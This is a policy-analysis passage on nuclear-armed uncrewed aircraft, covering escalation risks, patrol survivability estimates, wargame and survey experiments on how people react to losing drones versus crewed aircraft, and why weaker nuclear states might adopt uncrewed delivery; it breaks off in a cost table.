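In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, Depp and Scharre (2024) called for an official US policy against putting nuclear weapons on recoverable uncrewed aircraft or undersea vehicles. Their main reason, as in the 2019 paper, was that leaders would be relying on a drone's communication links and software before they had decided to strike. As a warning, they cited a small Army drone that lost contact with its operators in Arizona in 2017 and flew more than 600 miles to the Denver area.

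Some opponents of uncrewed nuclear delivery argue that nuclear weapons are secure only if people keep direct, physical control of them until the decision to strike. Silo-based missiles don't meet this demanding standard, since nobody sits beside them. Physical control also carries risks, because the airborne crews of the early 1960s had so much of it that they could have dropped their bombs without permission. But the policy these opponents recommend would require little change from the United States, since the Air Force already plans to fly the B-21 with two pilots. It would also give American diplomats a specific commitment to seek from other countries.

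Existing promises are less definite. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* quotes a 2026 Russian report claiming a "decisive role" for human judgment in nuclear weapons, and a November 2025 Chinese white paper assigning humans "the ultimate responsibility". The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) finds limited clarity about national positions on human control. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons by itself, though they have made no formal commitment against one. Like the American commitments, this language would permit a nuclear-armed drone. It does not cover the hours before a strike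 order, when software would be flying the weapons.

Horowitz and his colleagues also warn that automation can narrow leaders' options. Before takeoff, operators would have to decide what the aircraft should do if it lost contact. If they programmed it to return home, an enemy could end the patrol by jamming its communications. If they programmed it to keep waiting, it could do so only until its fuel ran low.

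A state could also program a drone to attack if jamming cuts it off from its operators, which would make jamming very dangerous for the enemy. That threat deters only if the enemy believes it, and outsiders cannot see the drone's software. Horowitz and colleagues compare the problem to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window. A state that secretly programmed its drones to attack would be like a driver who tore out the wheel but kept it in the car, because it would lose the ability to stop them and gain no deterrence.

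### A drone that strays

SIPRI (2025) defines accidental escalation as escalation that results from mistaken or unauthorized actions. A straying drone could cause it only if the drone were within range of another country, a fault defeated its backups, and the other government mistook the flight for a deliberate act.

During a crisis, a software fault could send a nuclear-armed drone past the point where it should turn back, and its operators might get no response when they try to contact it. The adversary, tracking the drone on radar, might put its own nuclear forces on alert and shoot the drone down. The drone's owner, who may not yet know about the fault, could see those forces going on alert and put its own on alert too, making the crisis much worse even if no bomb explodes.

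Software faults can also affect several aircraft at once. In 2007, eight F-22 fighters lost navigation, fuel systems and some communications when they crossed the International Date Line. The pilots followed their tankers home. If four armed drones left their routes together, an adversary would find it hard to believe they had all malfunctioned.

If a nuclear-armed drone strayed towards an adversary, coded locks would make an accidental nuclear explosion very unlikely, and distance would give its owner time to explain. From a patrol area 1,700 kilometres away, a drone flying at the speed of an airliner would take two hours to arrive. But the owner might have to tell the adversary where a stealthy nuclear aircraft was and ask for help in shooting it down, which governments would hate to do. A pilot on board could talk to the crews of intercepting fighters, follow them to a runway or at least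 signal peaceful intent.

Horowitz and his co-authors write that past accidents have often increased tension between countries but have not led to escalation. This suggests that any one accident is unlikely to lead to nuclear war. However, even a small risk could add up over decades of patrols, and most of the record comes from crewed aircraft.

### A patrol that looks like an attack

Inadvertent escalation begins with a deliberate act. For example, a government might move its drone patrol closer to an adversary's coast to show resolve, and the adversary might conclude that an attack has started. The drones have not malfunctioned, but the government has misjudged what the adversary will tolerate.

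Whether nuclear-armed drones steady or unsettle a crisis depends heavily on which mistake the adversary fears more. American officials worry mainly about false alarms. Chinese officials worry more about missing a real attack, according to research by Lora Saalman that Horowitz and colleagues cite. A military with that fear would probably interpret a stealthy aircraft near its coast as an attack.

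Computers can reinforce fears of a surprise attack. The Soviet Union's VRYAN program compared the strength of the two superpowers and was meant to detect when the United States was gaining a decisive advantage. Soviet intelligence officers tended to submit information that confirmed what their leaders already suspected, so the program's analysis reinforced those suspicions. During NATO's Able Archer command exercise in 1983, Moscow reportedly put some of its forces on higher alert in case the exercise was cover for a real attack. A similar program today might count every armed drone that took off as a sign of coming war, even though a state preparing to retaliate can look just like one preparing to strike first.

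The small size of a patrol might help steady a crisis. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system signaled five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction, partly because five was a strangely small number for a surprise attack and partly because radar had not picked them up. Four drones would likewise be too few to disarm a country with hundreds of missiles, but they could threaten a country with a small arsenal at a few bases, or a capital where the leaders had gathered.

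Governments could reduce the danger by announcing patrol areas and keeping aircraft inside them. A 1989 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a limited precedent. It requires each side to give at least 14 days' notice of one major exercise a year that involves heavy bombers. Notice of routine drone patrols would be more useful, but a state that relied on hiding its aircraft would not want to give it.

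### Unknown loads and empty cockpits

An adversary has to guess whether a B-21 is carrying conventional or nuclear bombs, because the aircraft can deliver both and looks the same from outside either way. A government that mistakes a conventional raid for a nuclear one may respond with nuclear weapons. If it makes the opposite mistake, it may shoot down a nuclear-armed aircraft believing it is stopping an ordinary raid.

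Crewed bombers pose the same problem, and arms control never solved it. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, let inspectors count the nuclear weapons loaded on selected bombers at their bases, but these inspections could not show what a bomber carried on a particular flight. They stopped in 2020 and, as Perry World House notes, the treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

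Lowther's design would have removed most of the doubt about the payload, because a drone with no conventional role would carry either nuclear weapons or nothing. But an adversary would have to treat every flight as nuclear.

A rule that people must be aboard whenever a B-21 carries nuclear weapons would also help. If other governments believed the rule and knew that a B-21 had no crew, they could conclude that its weapons were conventional. But they would rarely know whether a bomber had a crew, since nobody can see into the cockpit of a stealth aircraft hundreds of kilometres away.

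If an adversary knew that an aircraft had no crew, it might be more willing to shoot it down because it could expect a mild response. Experiments suggest that people retaliate less for a lost drone than for a lost crew. An adversary might fire on a drone to test its owner's resolve, then find that it had destroyed part of a nuclear force. The owner might see the loss as the start of a disarming attack. Strong retaliation would risk a war over an uncrewed aircraft, but if the owner did nothing, the adversary could shoot down the next one too, and a state with only four in the air would then have lost half its patrol.

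The owner could warn that it would treat an attack on any patrol aircraft as an attack on its nuclear forces. The warning would be more credible if the aircraft carried only nuclear weapons, and less credible if the owner had ignored earlier drone losses.

Keeping the patrol over the owner's territory would avoid much of this. An aircraft waiting there would survive an attack on its base just as well, and the adversary would have fewer chances to misread it or shoot it down. But it would send a weaker warning and take longer to reach a target, and any crash would scatter plutonium at home. Aircraft on patrol would therefore survive best over home territory and signal best closer to the adversary, though proponents tend to list survival and signaling together as benefits of endurance.

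### A war started by someone else

Catalytic escalation requires a third party that wants two nuclear states to fight and can hide its role in starting the war. A hacker working for that party might reroute a drone across a border during a crisis. The country it entered would blame the drone's owner and might respond within minutes, long before anyone could examine the software.

Disconnecting the drone from its operators would not keep every hacker out. Horowitz and colleagues note that an enemy could plant malicious code through maintenance computers or by getting physical access to the aircraft. On a crewed bomber, the crew could disconnect a compromised system by hand if they noticed the problem and the designers had installed a switch.

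The 2019 paper describes hackers taking over a nuclear-armed drone as less likely than simple loss of control, which seems right. The hackers would have to defeat encryption and several checks without being noticed, and to set off a nuclear explosion they would also need to get past the weapon's coded lock. Diverting the aircraft would be easier and could do a lot of harm by itself. But anyone able to do that might also be able to hack a conventional drone or fake a warning on a radar screen, so banning nuclear-armed drones would remove only one of several hacking risks.

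Designers could make a hack less dangerous by keeping the weapon controls physically separate from the flight computers. They could also add an independent radio channel for ordering the aircraft to ditch, although hackers might attack that channel too. The best protection may be a government that can wait before responding to a single strange event. Waiting is easier for a state with secure nuclear forces.

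### Striking before it is too late

A government launches a preemptive strike when it believes an enemy attack is coming and hopes to suffer less by striking first. Drones could make such a strike more or less likely, depending on when they take off.

If a state normally keeps all its nuclear aircraft on the ground and launches them only in a crisis, the launch meant to protect them gives its adversary a reason to attack before they are all airborne. The adversary knows that it can destroy the aircraft now and that doing so will be much harder in an hour. Thomas Schelling called this kind of pressure a premium on haste. A daily patrol avoids this pressure because some aircraft are always out of reach. It therefore prevents preemption better than a crisis launch, but the state has to accept the accidents that come with year-round flying.

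The adversary may also fear the patrol itself, because a stealthy drone might arrive without warning, whereas radars and satellites can detect a missile launch. Drones are slower than missiles, however. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to reach its target, so a drone flying at 850 kilometres an hour would have to start within about 425 kilometres of the target to arrive sooner.

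Schwartz and Horowitz describe a related 2019 argument by Lowther and McGiffin that stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave less time to respond to a first strike. An adversary could make the same argument about the aircraft that Lowther and McGiffin have both proposed.

Whether a patrol of four nuclear-armed drones would prompt an adversary to strike first depends on the adversary's forces as well as the owner's. A country that could still retaliate after losing its capital and air bases would have little reason to strike first, but one that kept its few missiles at known sites might think it had to.

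### Twenty aircraft on two bases

The table covers a hypothetical state with 20 nuclear-armed aircraft at two bases and no other nuclear forces. The state keeps four of the aircraft in the air at all times. In this scenario, a surprise nuclear strike destroys both bases, and the patrol loses one aircraft for every 100,000 hours it flies. The figures exclude training flights.

| Armed patrol | Aircraft that survive the strike | Patrol hours a year | Expected losses a year |
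|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two aircraft, all year | 2 | 17,520 | 0.18 |
| Four aircraft, all year | 4 | 35,040 | 0.35 |
| Four aircraft, 30 days of crisis | 4 in those 30 days, otherwise 0 | 2,880 | 0.03 |

Four surviving weapons could be a serious threat. If each has a 50 percent chance of reaching its target, independently of the others, the chance that at least one gets there is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 percent. Horowitz and his co-authors argue that even a small chance that one surviving weapon would destroy a city could deter an attack.

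But the four aircraft also need an order to attack. If they follow the turn-back rule and there is only a 50 percent chance that anyone survives to send the order, the chance of retaliation falls to about 47 percent. The state could raise that figure by spending money on bunkers and radios. Programming the drones to attack when they lose contact would also raise it and cost less, but would be far more dangerous.

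Whether losing 0.35 aircraft a year is acceptable depends on how likely an attack is. Suppose the government considers a nuclear strike on its bases 1,000 times as bad as losing one armed aircraft. The patrol is worthwhile only if it lowers the yearly chance of a strike by more than 0.35 ÷ 1,000, or 0.035 percentage points. Even perfect deterrence would not justify the losses if the yearly chance without a patrol is 1 in 10,000, but if that chance is 1 in 100, the patrol has to prevent only about one strike in thirty.

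That calculation assumes that a lost aircraft never starts a war. If one loss in 1,000 led to a war as bad as the strike, the required reduction would double. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows the true ones, but they show that a patrol that is sensible in a dangerous decade could be reckless in a quiet one.

Flying only in a crisis would reduce the expected losses by more than 90 percent, but it would bring back the problem of haste. It would also weaken the case for drones, since crews can keep up a patrol for a month, as Strategic Air Command did with 65 bombers in 1962. A state could even keep four crewed aircraft on patrol year-round with 20 crews, each flying one 24-hour patrol every five days. A drone patrol should therefore be compared with a crewed one, and both leave four surviving aircraft if the aircraft are equally reliable.

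The flying would be hard on the aircraft in either case. Each of the 20 would have to fly about 1,750 hours a year, more than six times a rough average for the US B-52. Airliners fly more, but bombers are not built or maintained like airliners.

The patrol would help less against a conventional attack like Ukraine's on Russian air bases in June 2025. President Zelenskyy claimed that the attack damaged or destroyed 34 percent of Russia's cruise-missile bombers, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?*. If a similar attack disabled 34 percent of the 16 parked aircraft, ten or eleven would remain, so the state would still have a usable force without the patrol.

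### What changes when a state has submarines

If the same state also had a missile submarine at sea with a 95 percent chance of surviving and retaliating, adding the drones would raise the chance of retaliation to a little over 97 percent. Without the submarine, they raised it from zero to 47 percent. The drone patrol is therefore about twenty times as valuable to a state that has nothing else, though both states would lose armed aircraft at the same rate. The difference in value would probably be even larger in practice, because destroying one command post might prevent an order from reaching either the submarine or the drones.

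An analysis hosted by the Cato Institute makes a similar argument about the actual US bomber force. Unless the Air Force disperses its bombers, an attacker needs to hit only five well-known airfields, so the bombers add little to deterrence of a large nuclear attack. American submarines, which are much harder to find, already provide most of the security that airborne drones would offer.

This conclusion would change if somebody learned to track submarines. Some analysts expect large numbers of cheap underwater drones to make the oceans effectively transparent. Horowitz and colleagues doubt it, because small drones have weak sensors and limited endurance, and they struggle to send data through water. An attacker would also have to find and sink every submarine at nearly the same time. Governments may want extra insurance anyway. Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*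 that the United States, China and Russia are all trying to modernize their arsenals to close what they see as gaps in deterrence.

The accident risk is the same with or without submarines, because a drone with a broken engine comes down with its bomb wherever it is flying. Submarines do change the danger of escalation after a shootdown. A government with submarines at sea can lose a drone and spend a week finding out what happened, while a government without them that has just lost a quarter of its drone patrol may think it has only hours.

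Signaling is the benefit most likely to remain if a state also has submarines, which are poorly suited to it. But a state that can build a nuclear-armed drone of this size can probably also build a crewed bomber. Flying the crewed bomber would send the same warning and show that the state was willing to risk two lives, and the crew could bring it home if the radio failed.

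## What wargames and survey experiments have found

Much of the argument about crises depends on a guess that governments react less strongly to losing a drone than to losing a crew. Researchers can test this by describing the same incident to randomly assigned groups and changing one detail, such as whether the aircraft had a crew. If the groups respond differently, that detail is probably the reason. No published experiment appears to have done this with a nuclear-armed aircraft. The closest ones concern reconnaissance aircraft, conventional attack aircraft and computers that launch nuclear weapons.

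### A lost Predator and a lost crew

In autumn 2017, Erik Lin-Greenberg, an MIT political scientist and Air Force reservist, ran a set of wargames at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Harvard, which he describes in *Game of Drones* (2019). He randomly divided 28 players with military experience into seven teams, each acting as a planning cell at an American air operations centre. In the scenario, a fictional country, Katunia, had shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft over a US ally's territory. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an MQ-1 Predator drone, and three that it was an MC-12 Liberty whose crew of four had died. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

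In *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022), all three teams that had lost a crew recommended military strikes, and none of the teams that had lost a drone did. Two of the three also sent troops into the fictional country of Katunia to recover the bodies. An Army colonel on one of those teams said, "The gloves are off." The drone teams preferred measures such as a protest at the United Nations, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force.

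Lin-Greenberg cautions that seven games are too few for statistical inference, but the result is unlikely to be due to chance. If exactly three teams were going to recommend strikes regardless of what they had lost, random assignment would have put all three in the crewed group only one time in 35.

The cause of the difference is less clear, because the two aircraft differed in more than their crews. An MC-12 costs about $17 million and a Predator just over $4 million, and one player called the Predator "a mostly disposable asset". Price may not matter much, though. When Iran shot down a $130 million US Navy drone in 2019, the United States responded with a cyberattack, and President Trump said that having someone aboard would have made "a big, big difference".

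A nuclear weapon in the wreckage would matter far more than the price of the aircraft. An officer on one of the drone teams said that if they had lost an "extremely sensitive" aircraft, the United States could send in special operations forces or bomb the wreck, though he thought this would carry a high risk of escalation. His team left the Predator where it was because it contained little worth protecting. They might have been much less restrained if the drone had carried a B61-12.

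### When the pilot survives

The wargames could not separate the effect of having a crew from the effect of the crew's deaths. A survey experiment in Lin-Greenberg's dissertation, *Remote Controlled Restraint* (2019), separates the two better. In the experiment, an adversary shoots down a US reconnaissance aircraft in international airspace. The aircraft is either a Global Hawk drone or a crewed U-2 whose pilot is killed, captured or rescued. Respondents chose one of five responses: no action, a diplomatic protest, economic sanctions, a show of force, or a limited airstrike on the missile site. The table gives the shares who chose one of the two military options, calculated from his results for 78 officers and 1,609 members of the American public.

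| Aircraft lost | Officers: show of force or strike | Officers: strike only | Public: show of force or strike | Public: strike only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 37% | 21% | 20% | 8% |
| U-2, pilot rescued | 53% | 32% | 36% | 16% |
| U-2, pilot captured | 68% | 26% | 50% | 21% |
| U-2, pilot killed | 81% | 57% | 47% | 27% |

The most useful comparison is between the drone and the U-2 whose pilot was rescued, since nobody died or was captured in either case. Members of the public were still nearly twice as likely to want a military response for the U-2, which suggests that people object to an attack on a crew even when the crew survives. The officers' answers differed in the same direction, but only slightly, with ten wanting a military response for the U-2 and seven for the drone. Lin-Greenberg later surveyed 158 officers with a similar scenario and again found more support for escalation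 when the aircraft had a crew, whether or not the pilot died.

Not everyone agreed that the crew should matter. An Air Force lieutenant colonel wrote that whether the aircraft had a pilot "should be immaterial to the policy response", though a death would make the loss far more tragic. About a fifth of the officers would have bombed the missile site in response to the loss of an unarmed drone.

### Restraint and temptation

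A weaker response can calm a crisis by giving both sides a chance to stop escalating. A government that has lost only an uncrewed aircraft can protest, move its flights farther from the border or say nothing, which gives the other side less reason to prepare for an attack. Leaders also have more time to find out what happened when no crew members have been captured or killed.

But an adversary who expects a weak response has less reason to hold fire. Lin-Greenberg tested this in his dissertation by asking about an armed aircraft that approached a coalition base in the Middle East and did not answer radio calls. Among officers, 20 of 39 were willing to shoot it down when it was a Shahed 129 drone, but only 4 of 39 when it was a crewed Su-25 attack aircraft. In a separate sample of 303 members of the public, the figures were 36 percent for the drone and 9 percent for the Su-25.

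The officers were also more suspicious of the drone. Twenty-three of the 39 who faced it mentioned hostile intent or the need to defend the base, compared with 14 of those who faced the Su-25. One officer suggested that the Su-25 might be having radio problems. An uncrewed aircraft that has lost its link does have a radio problem, but these answers suggest that its owner should not count on the other side to assume so.

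NATO countries have made a similar distinction in practice. MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* notes that they typically try to shoot down Russian drones in their airspace, but intercepted three Russian fighters over Estonia in September 2025 without trying to shoot them down. In the same article, Lin-Greenberg warns of a "moral hazard" in which leaders may get into more confrontations if they think losing a drone matters little.

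*Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* (Horowitz, Scharre and FitzGerald, 2017) reports a CNAS survey about a territorial dispute between two countries. Among 259 Americans recruited online, 72 percent approved of shooting down the other country's aircraft if it was a drone, and 45 percent if it had a crew. If their own side had lost a drone, 23 percent approved of shooting down the next military plane the adversary sent, compared with 64 percent if it had lost a crewed aircraft.

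If approval rates were probabilities, a drone flight would lead to a shootdown and then to retaliation in about 17 percent of cases (0.72 × 0.23), and a crewed flight would do so in about 29 percent (0.45 × 0.64). By this rough estimate, the drone would be safer on each flight, but a government that flew drones more than about 1.7 times as often as crewed aircraft would lose that advantage.

The same calculation with Lin-Greenberg's officers gives the opposite result. Multiplying the share willing to shoot down an intruder by the share supporting a military response gives 0.51 × 0.37, or about 19 percent, for the drone. For the crewed aircraft, assuming the pilot dies, it gives 0.10 × 0.81, or about 8 percent. Neither result is a forecast, because the officers' answers measure approval rather than probability and the two questions described different aircraft in different places. But the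 results show that restraint after a shootdown is not enough to conclude that drones make a crisis safer, since an adversary's greater readiness to shoot could outweigh it.

Amer Alnajar of Kennesaw State University makes a related criticism of Lin-Greenberg's 2025 book, *The Remote Revolution*, which argues that drones lead to more frequent but milder conflicts. Alnajar writes that the experiments examine one incident at a time and that Lin-Greenberg never works out whether more frequent, milder incidents add up to less violence overall. The cumulative effect matters even more for a nuclear patrol, which would fly every day for years.

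Lin-Greenberg also expects a state's restraint to fade if an adversary keeps shooting down its drones, and to fade sooner if the state has few drones, as one with a small nuclear patrol would.

### Beyond American respondents

People in other countries may distinguish less between drones and crewed aircraft. CNAS also put its questions to 263 people in India. They were more willing to deploy a drone than a crewed aircraft, but their support for shooting down an aircraft, or for escalating after losing one, showed no statistically significant difference between the two types. They were also much more willing than the Americans to escalate over a lost drone. CNAS suggests that the long dispute with Pakistan over Kashmir may explain this. If so, Americans' answers about distant or imaginary countries may be a poor guide to how two nuclear-armed neighbours would behave.

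CNAS also surveyed 656 people recruited as experts, nearly half of whom had served in the military. Their answers about escalation were close to those of the American public. But across all of CNAS's samples, people who had served were more likely than others to support escalation after the loss of a drone. This is a reason for caution because military officers would advise on how to respond if a nuclear-armed drone were lost.

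About 52 percent of Americans surveyed by CNAS would send a drone into disputed airspace where it had an even chance of being shot down, and support was about ten points lower for sending a crewed aircraft. If sending a drone is politically easier, it is probably a weaker signal of a government's willingness to fight. This is an inference, because CNAS did not ask how an adversary would interpret either flight.

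European results on the use of force also differ from what the American ones might suggest. In survey experiments in Italy, Poland and Germany, Alparone et al. (2025) found that removing the physical risk to soldiers did not significantly change support for drone strikes compared with traditional military operations (*Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes*). A newer experiment by Ondřej Rosendorf and colleagues in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China varied what respondents knew about targeting risks and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*. It studied support for autonomous weapons, which is a separate issue from whether an aircraft has a crew.

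### Threats from a computer

In the experiments most relevant to nuclear weapons, Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested whether a nuclear threat is more believable when a computer will carry it out. They reasoned from the game of chicken that a leader may back down at the last moment, while a computer will do so only if programmed to.

These experiments concern automated launch decisions, and no participants were told about an uncrewed aircraft. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version humans remain in control, and in the other Russia's artificial intelligence launches a weapon automatically if its early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft.

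*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026), first circulated in 2025, reports three experiments. The first two used online samples of the British public, in September 2023 and February 2024, and each person saw one version of the threat. For the third, in October 2024, YouGov surveyed 117 Members of Parliament, who saw both versions in random order. The table shows what changed when the threat was automated.

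| Question | Public, first study (800 people) | Public, second study (about 1,060 people) | MPs (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is Russia to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crosses the line? | 12 points higher | Higher | 0.6 points higher, not statistically significant |
| Should Britain help cross the line? | Less support; strong opposition rose from 11% to 20% | Less support, but not statistically significant | Support about 9 points lower |
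| How likely is Russia to use a nuclear weapon by mistake? | 13 points higher | Higher | 1.6 points higher, not statistically significant |

The evidence that automation makes threats more credible is therefore mixed. Automation made the threat more credible to the public but not to the MPs, who put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 percent in both versions. Yet the MPs were less willing to defy the automated threat, which is what a leader making it would want. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought an automated threat would give them a better excuse for backing down. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them.

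Wording also mattered. In the first study, Schwartz and Horowitz told people in the automated version that a computer, "rather than Putin", would make the final decision. When they removed that sentence from the second study, and a matching sentence about Putin from the other version, the effect on support for crossing the line was no longer statistically significant. They used this milder wording for the MPs.

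Stating a nuclear threat explicitly affected MPs more than automating it did, according to a 2025 draft by Schwartz and Horowitz. Compared with a vaguer warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear weapons, an explicit threat raised the MPs' estimate of the likelihood of nuclear use by nearly four points. Automating the threat added only about half a point more.

The public also thought an automated system considerably more likely to launch by mistake, while the MPs saw little difference. Schwartz and Horowitz think politicians may be more confident that a government would test such a system before switching it on. If that confidence is misplaced, politicians might also approve a nuclear-armed drone too readily, though nobody has asked them about one.

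The results apply most to a drone programmed to attack if it loses contact with its operators, because software would then make the choice, and little to a drone that turns back without a valid order from the president. Schwartz and Horowitz told respondents that British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat and, in the automated version, that Russia had turned the system on. A real threat might persuade fewer people without such confirmation.

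Schwartz and Horowitz also describe a series of wargames on nuclear command systems by Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, published in 2023. The players included military officers, government officials and academics from several countries. Many of the players who could exploit a cyber weakness in an opponent's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the groups able to exploit such a weakness launched a nuclear attack. A nuclear-armed drone's control link could offer an opponent a similar weakness, although none of these games included such a link.

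### From a questionnaire to a crisis

Random assignment makes these studies good at showing how people react to a difference described to them, but they are much weaker evidence of what a president would do. A player who recommends a strike will not have to order it, and nobody will die if the recommendation is wrong. Lin-Greenberg notes that low stakes and short deadlines may make players more willing to take risks than in a real crisis. His teams also responded to a fixed script, so Katunia never retaliated and the players never faced the consequences of their first decision.

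Surveys of the public are still useful. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a review of 162 paired experiments in which political elites and ordinary citizens responded in the same direction more than 98 percent of the time. They also cite research showing that Israeli legislators were more willing to use force when the public supported it. But other studies have found that elites and the public differ widely in their support for using nuclear weapons. The MPs' answers about accidents are another reason not to treat the public as a substitute for decision-makers.

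### The missing experiment

A direct test would describe the same nuclear patrol to all respondents and vary only whether anyone was aboard. For example, four B-21-type bombers could be circling 1,000 kilometres from an adversary's coast during a crisis, with locked nuclear weapons and orders to turn back unless the president orders an attack. In one version, each bomber would carry two pilots, and in the other, two officers would fly it from a ground station. The price, route and rules would be the same in both, so respondents would have no reason to dismiss the uncrewed bomber as a cheap, old drone like the Predator.

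Half of the participants would play the adversary. They would estimate the chance that the patrol was the start of an attack, judge how willing the bombers' owner was to fight, and then decide whether to leave the bombers alone, intercept them, shoot one down or put their own nuclear forces on alert. The other half would play the owner after the adversary shot down one of the bombers, and would choose a response ranging from a private protest to a nuclear strike. In the crewed version, some participants would be told that the pilots survived and others that they died, as in Lin-Greenberg's survey.

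The researchers would also need to run the experiment with the same bombers carrying conventional weapons, to see whether a nuclear payload changes how much the crew matters. People might be as restrained about losing a nuclear-armed drone as they are about losing other drones, or they might see the shootdown as an attack on the country's nuclear forces and stop caring whether the bomber had a crew.

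The public version would be affordable. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 50 and 40 percent support, researchers would need just under 400 people in each group. To detect a ten-point change in the crew's effect when the payload becomes nuclear, they would need about 770 people in each of four groups, or some 3,100 for each role, and more if they also varied the pilots' fate. The world has too few senior nuclear commanders for samples of that size, and the House of Commons has only 650 members. Researchers would therefore have to show each official several versions, as Schwartz and Horowitz did with the MPs, and use a small number of wargames to study officials' reasoning.

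Another group of participants should be told that intelligence agencies do not know whether the bombers have crews. This would be the most realistic version, since a real adversary would rarely know. If these participants treated the bombers as uncrewed, putting pilots aboard would not protect the bombers from attack or show much resolve unless the adversary could verify that the pilots were there.

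## Why weaker nuclear states might choose uncrewed delivery

The United States gives up little by keeping crews in its nuclear bombers, because it also has missile submarines that would survive an attack. A poorer or more exposed nuclear state might see the choice differently. *Drone Proliferation* (Catalano Ewers, Fish and colleagues, 2017), a CNAS paper published that June with recommendations for the new Trump administration, noted that drones were spreading to nuclear-armed states, which could use them to deliver nuclear weapons. It added that countries without long-range bombers "may have more to gain" by doing so.

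They did not predict that any country would choose uncrewed nuclear delivery, and the only date they mentioned was the 2040s, which came from a Russian general. The best evidence on whether they were right is what nuclear states have said, tested and bought. That evidence is uneven because governments exaggerate what some weapons can do and keep some working ones secret.

### What a weaker state might gain

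The most serious incentive is fear of a disarming strike. Horowitz and colleagues expect the states least sure they could retaliate to accept the most risk from automation. If a country's enemies could destroy its few air bases and missile sites in an hour, its leaders might prefer a drone that sometimes crashes to a missile that would be destroyed before launch. Scharre told Discover that North Korea, Pakistan and India differ greatly from the United States in their vulnerability.

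Horowitz and his co-authors note that a drone might also do a bomber's job for less money and over a longer range. It needs no cockpit or ejection seats, and a state willing to lose it can double its range by sending it one way. The state may not have to design a new aircraft. Catalano Ewers and colleagues describe kits of sensors and controls that could convert existing aircraft of any size into drones, using software that costs almost nothing to copy. China has already converted retired J-6 fighters, a 1950s design, and North Korea still has Il-28 bombers, a design of about the same age.

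Some leaders have reason to distrust their own officers. Horowitz and his colleagues suggest that a regime afraid of a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people could control them. North Korean pilots flew their fighters to the South in 1953, 1983 and 1996, and a leader in Pyongyang would not want a pilot to defect with a nuclear bomb. Using a drone would remove that risk, but the leader would still have to trust the technicians who program it and load its weapon.

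Poor air forces have few trained crews. By outside estimates, North Korean fighter pilots fly only about 20 hours a year, far too little to prepare for long missions at night or in bad weather. Drones would help less than one might expect, because they also need skilled people. The US Air Force has needed well over a hundred people, many of them in skilled jobs, to keep a single Predator in the air around the clock.

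A state might also want such a weapon for prestige. That goal is easy to achieve, because a government can display a nuclear drone without building many of them or having one that works.

### Central control or delegation

The leader of a state with a small nuclear arsenal faces a difficult choice about who can order its use. If only the leader can, an enemy may hope to disable the whole arsenal by killing one person. If other people can too, a rival might seize the weapons or a frightened officer might launch them by mistake.

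38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022), published by a Washington website that specializes in North Korea, describes five ways in which Kim Jong Un could handle this:

- **Automatic:** Kim prepares an order in advance, and commanders carry it out if an attack removes him.
- **Devolution:** Authority passes down a line of successors.
- **Delegation:** Kim decides to use nuclear weapons and lets officers settle some of the details.
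- **Pre-delegation:** Officers may launch under set conditions, such as losing contact with Kim.
- **Hybrid:** Officers get this freedom only with short-range weapons, while Kim keeps control of the rest.

Uncrewed delivery seems best suited to the automatic model because software can store an order and carry it out without hesitating, but it doesn't solve the problem of the leader's death. Suppose Kim kept drones on patrol with coded locks on their weapons. If he died before sending the code, the drones would fly home and the enemy's strike would have succeeded. To prevent this, he could give someone else the code, which is delegation, or program the drones to attack when they lost contact, which could start a war if a radio failed.

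A patrol would also conflict with an old safeguard. Small nuclear states have often stored warheads apart from their missiles and aircraft so that no one commander has everything needed for an attack. 38 North suggests that the automatic model might also do this, with separate chains of command for warheads and delivery systems. But a drone on patrol must take off with its warhead aboard, so a leader who insists on tight control has reason to avoid patrols, even though they are what distinguishes a nuclear-armed drone from a missile.

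### What the drone would cost

Horowitz and his colleagues point out that cheaper drones are less likely to survive an enemy's defences. The United States reportedly lost 28 Reapers in the Iran war, which supports their point. As some evidence to the contrary, *North Korea's Deadly Drone Bonanza Is Coming to a Peninsula Near You* (Corrado, Alexandre and Ponomarenko, 2025) recounts that North Korea sent five drones across the border in December 2022 and that one reached Seoul. South Korea scrambled fighters and attack helicopters but failed to destroy any of the drones. However, those drones were hard to find because they were only a couple of metres across, and an aircraft that could lift a nuclear warhead would be much larger.

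The control link would be another weakness. North Korea is not known to have a communications satellite, so its operators would probably depend on direct radio. The curve of the Earth limits direct radio to a range in kilometres of roughly 4.1 times the square root of the aircraft's altitude in metres. For a drone at 7,500 metres, that is about 360 kilometres. Beyond that, North Korea would need relay aircraft or another country's satellites, or have to let the drone fly itself.

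Published cost figures are incomplete, and none is for a nuclear-armed drone. The table's figures for North Korean missiles are 2022 estimates by the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, a South Korean state research body.

| System | Rough cost | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| B-21 bomber | $692 million | Average procurement cost, in 2022 dollars |
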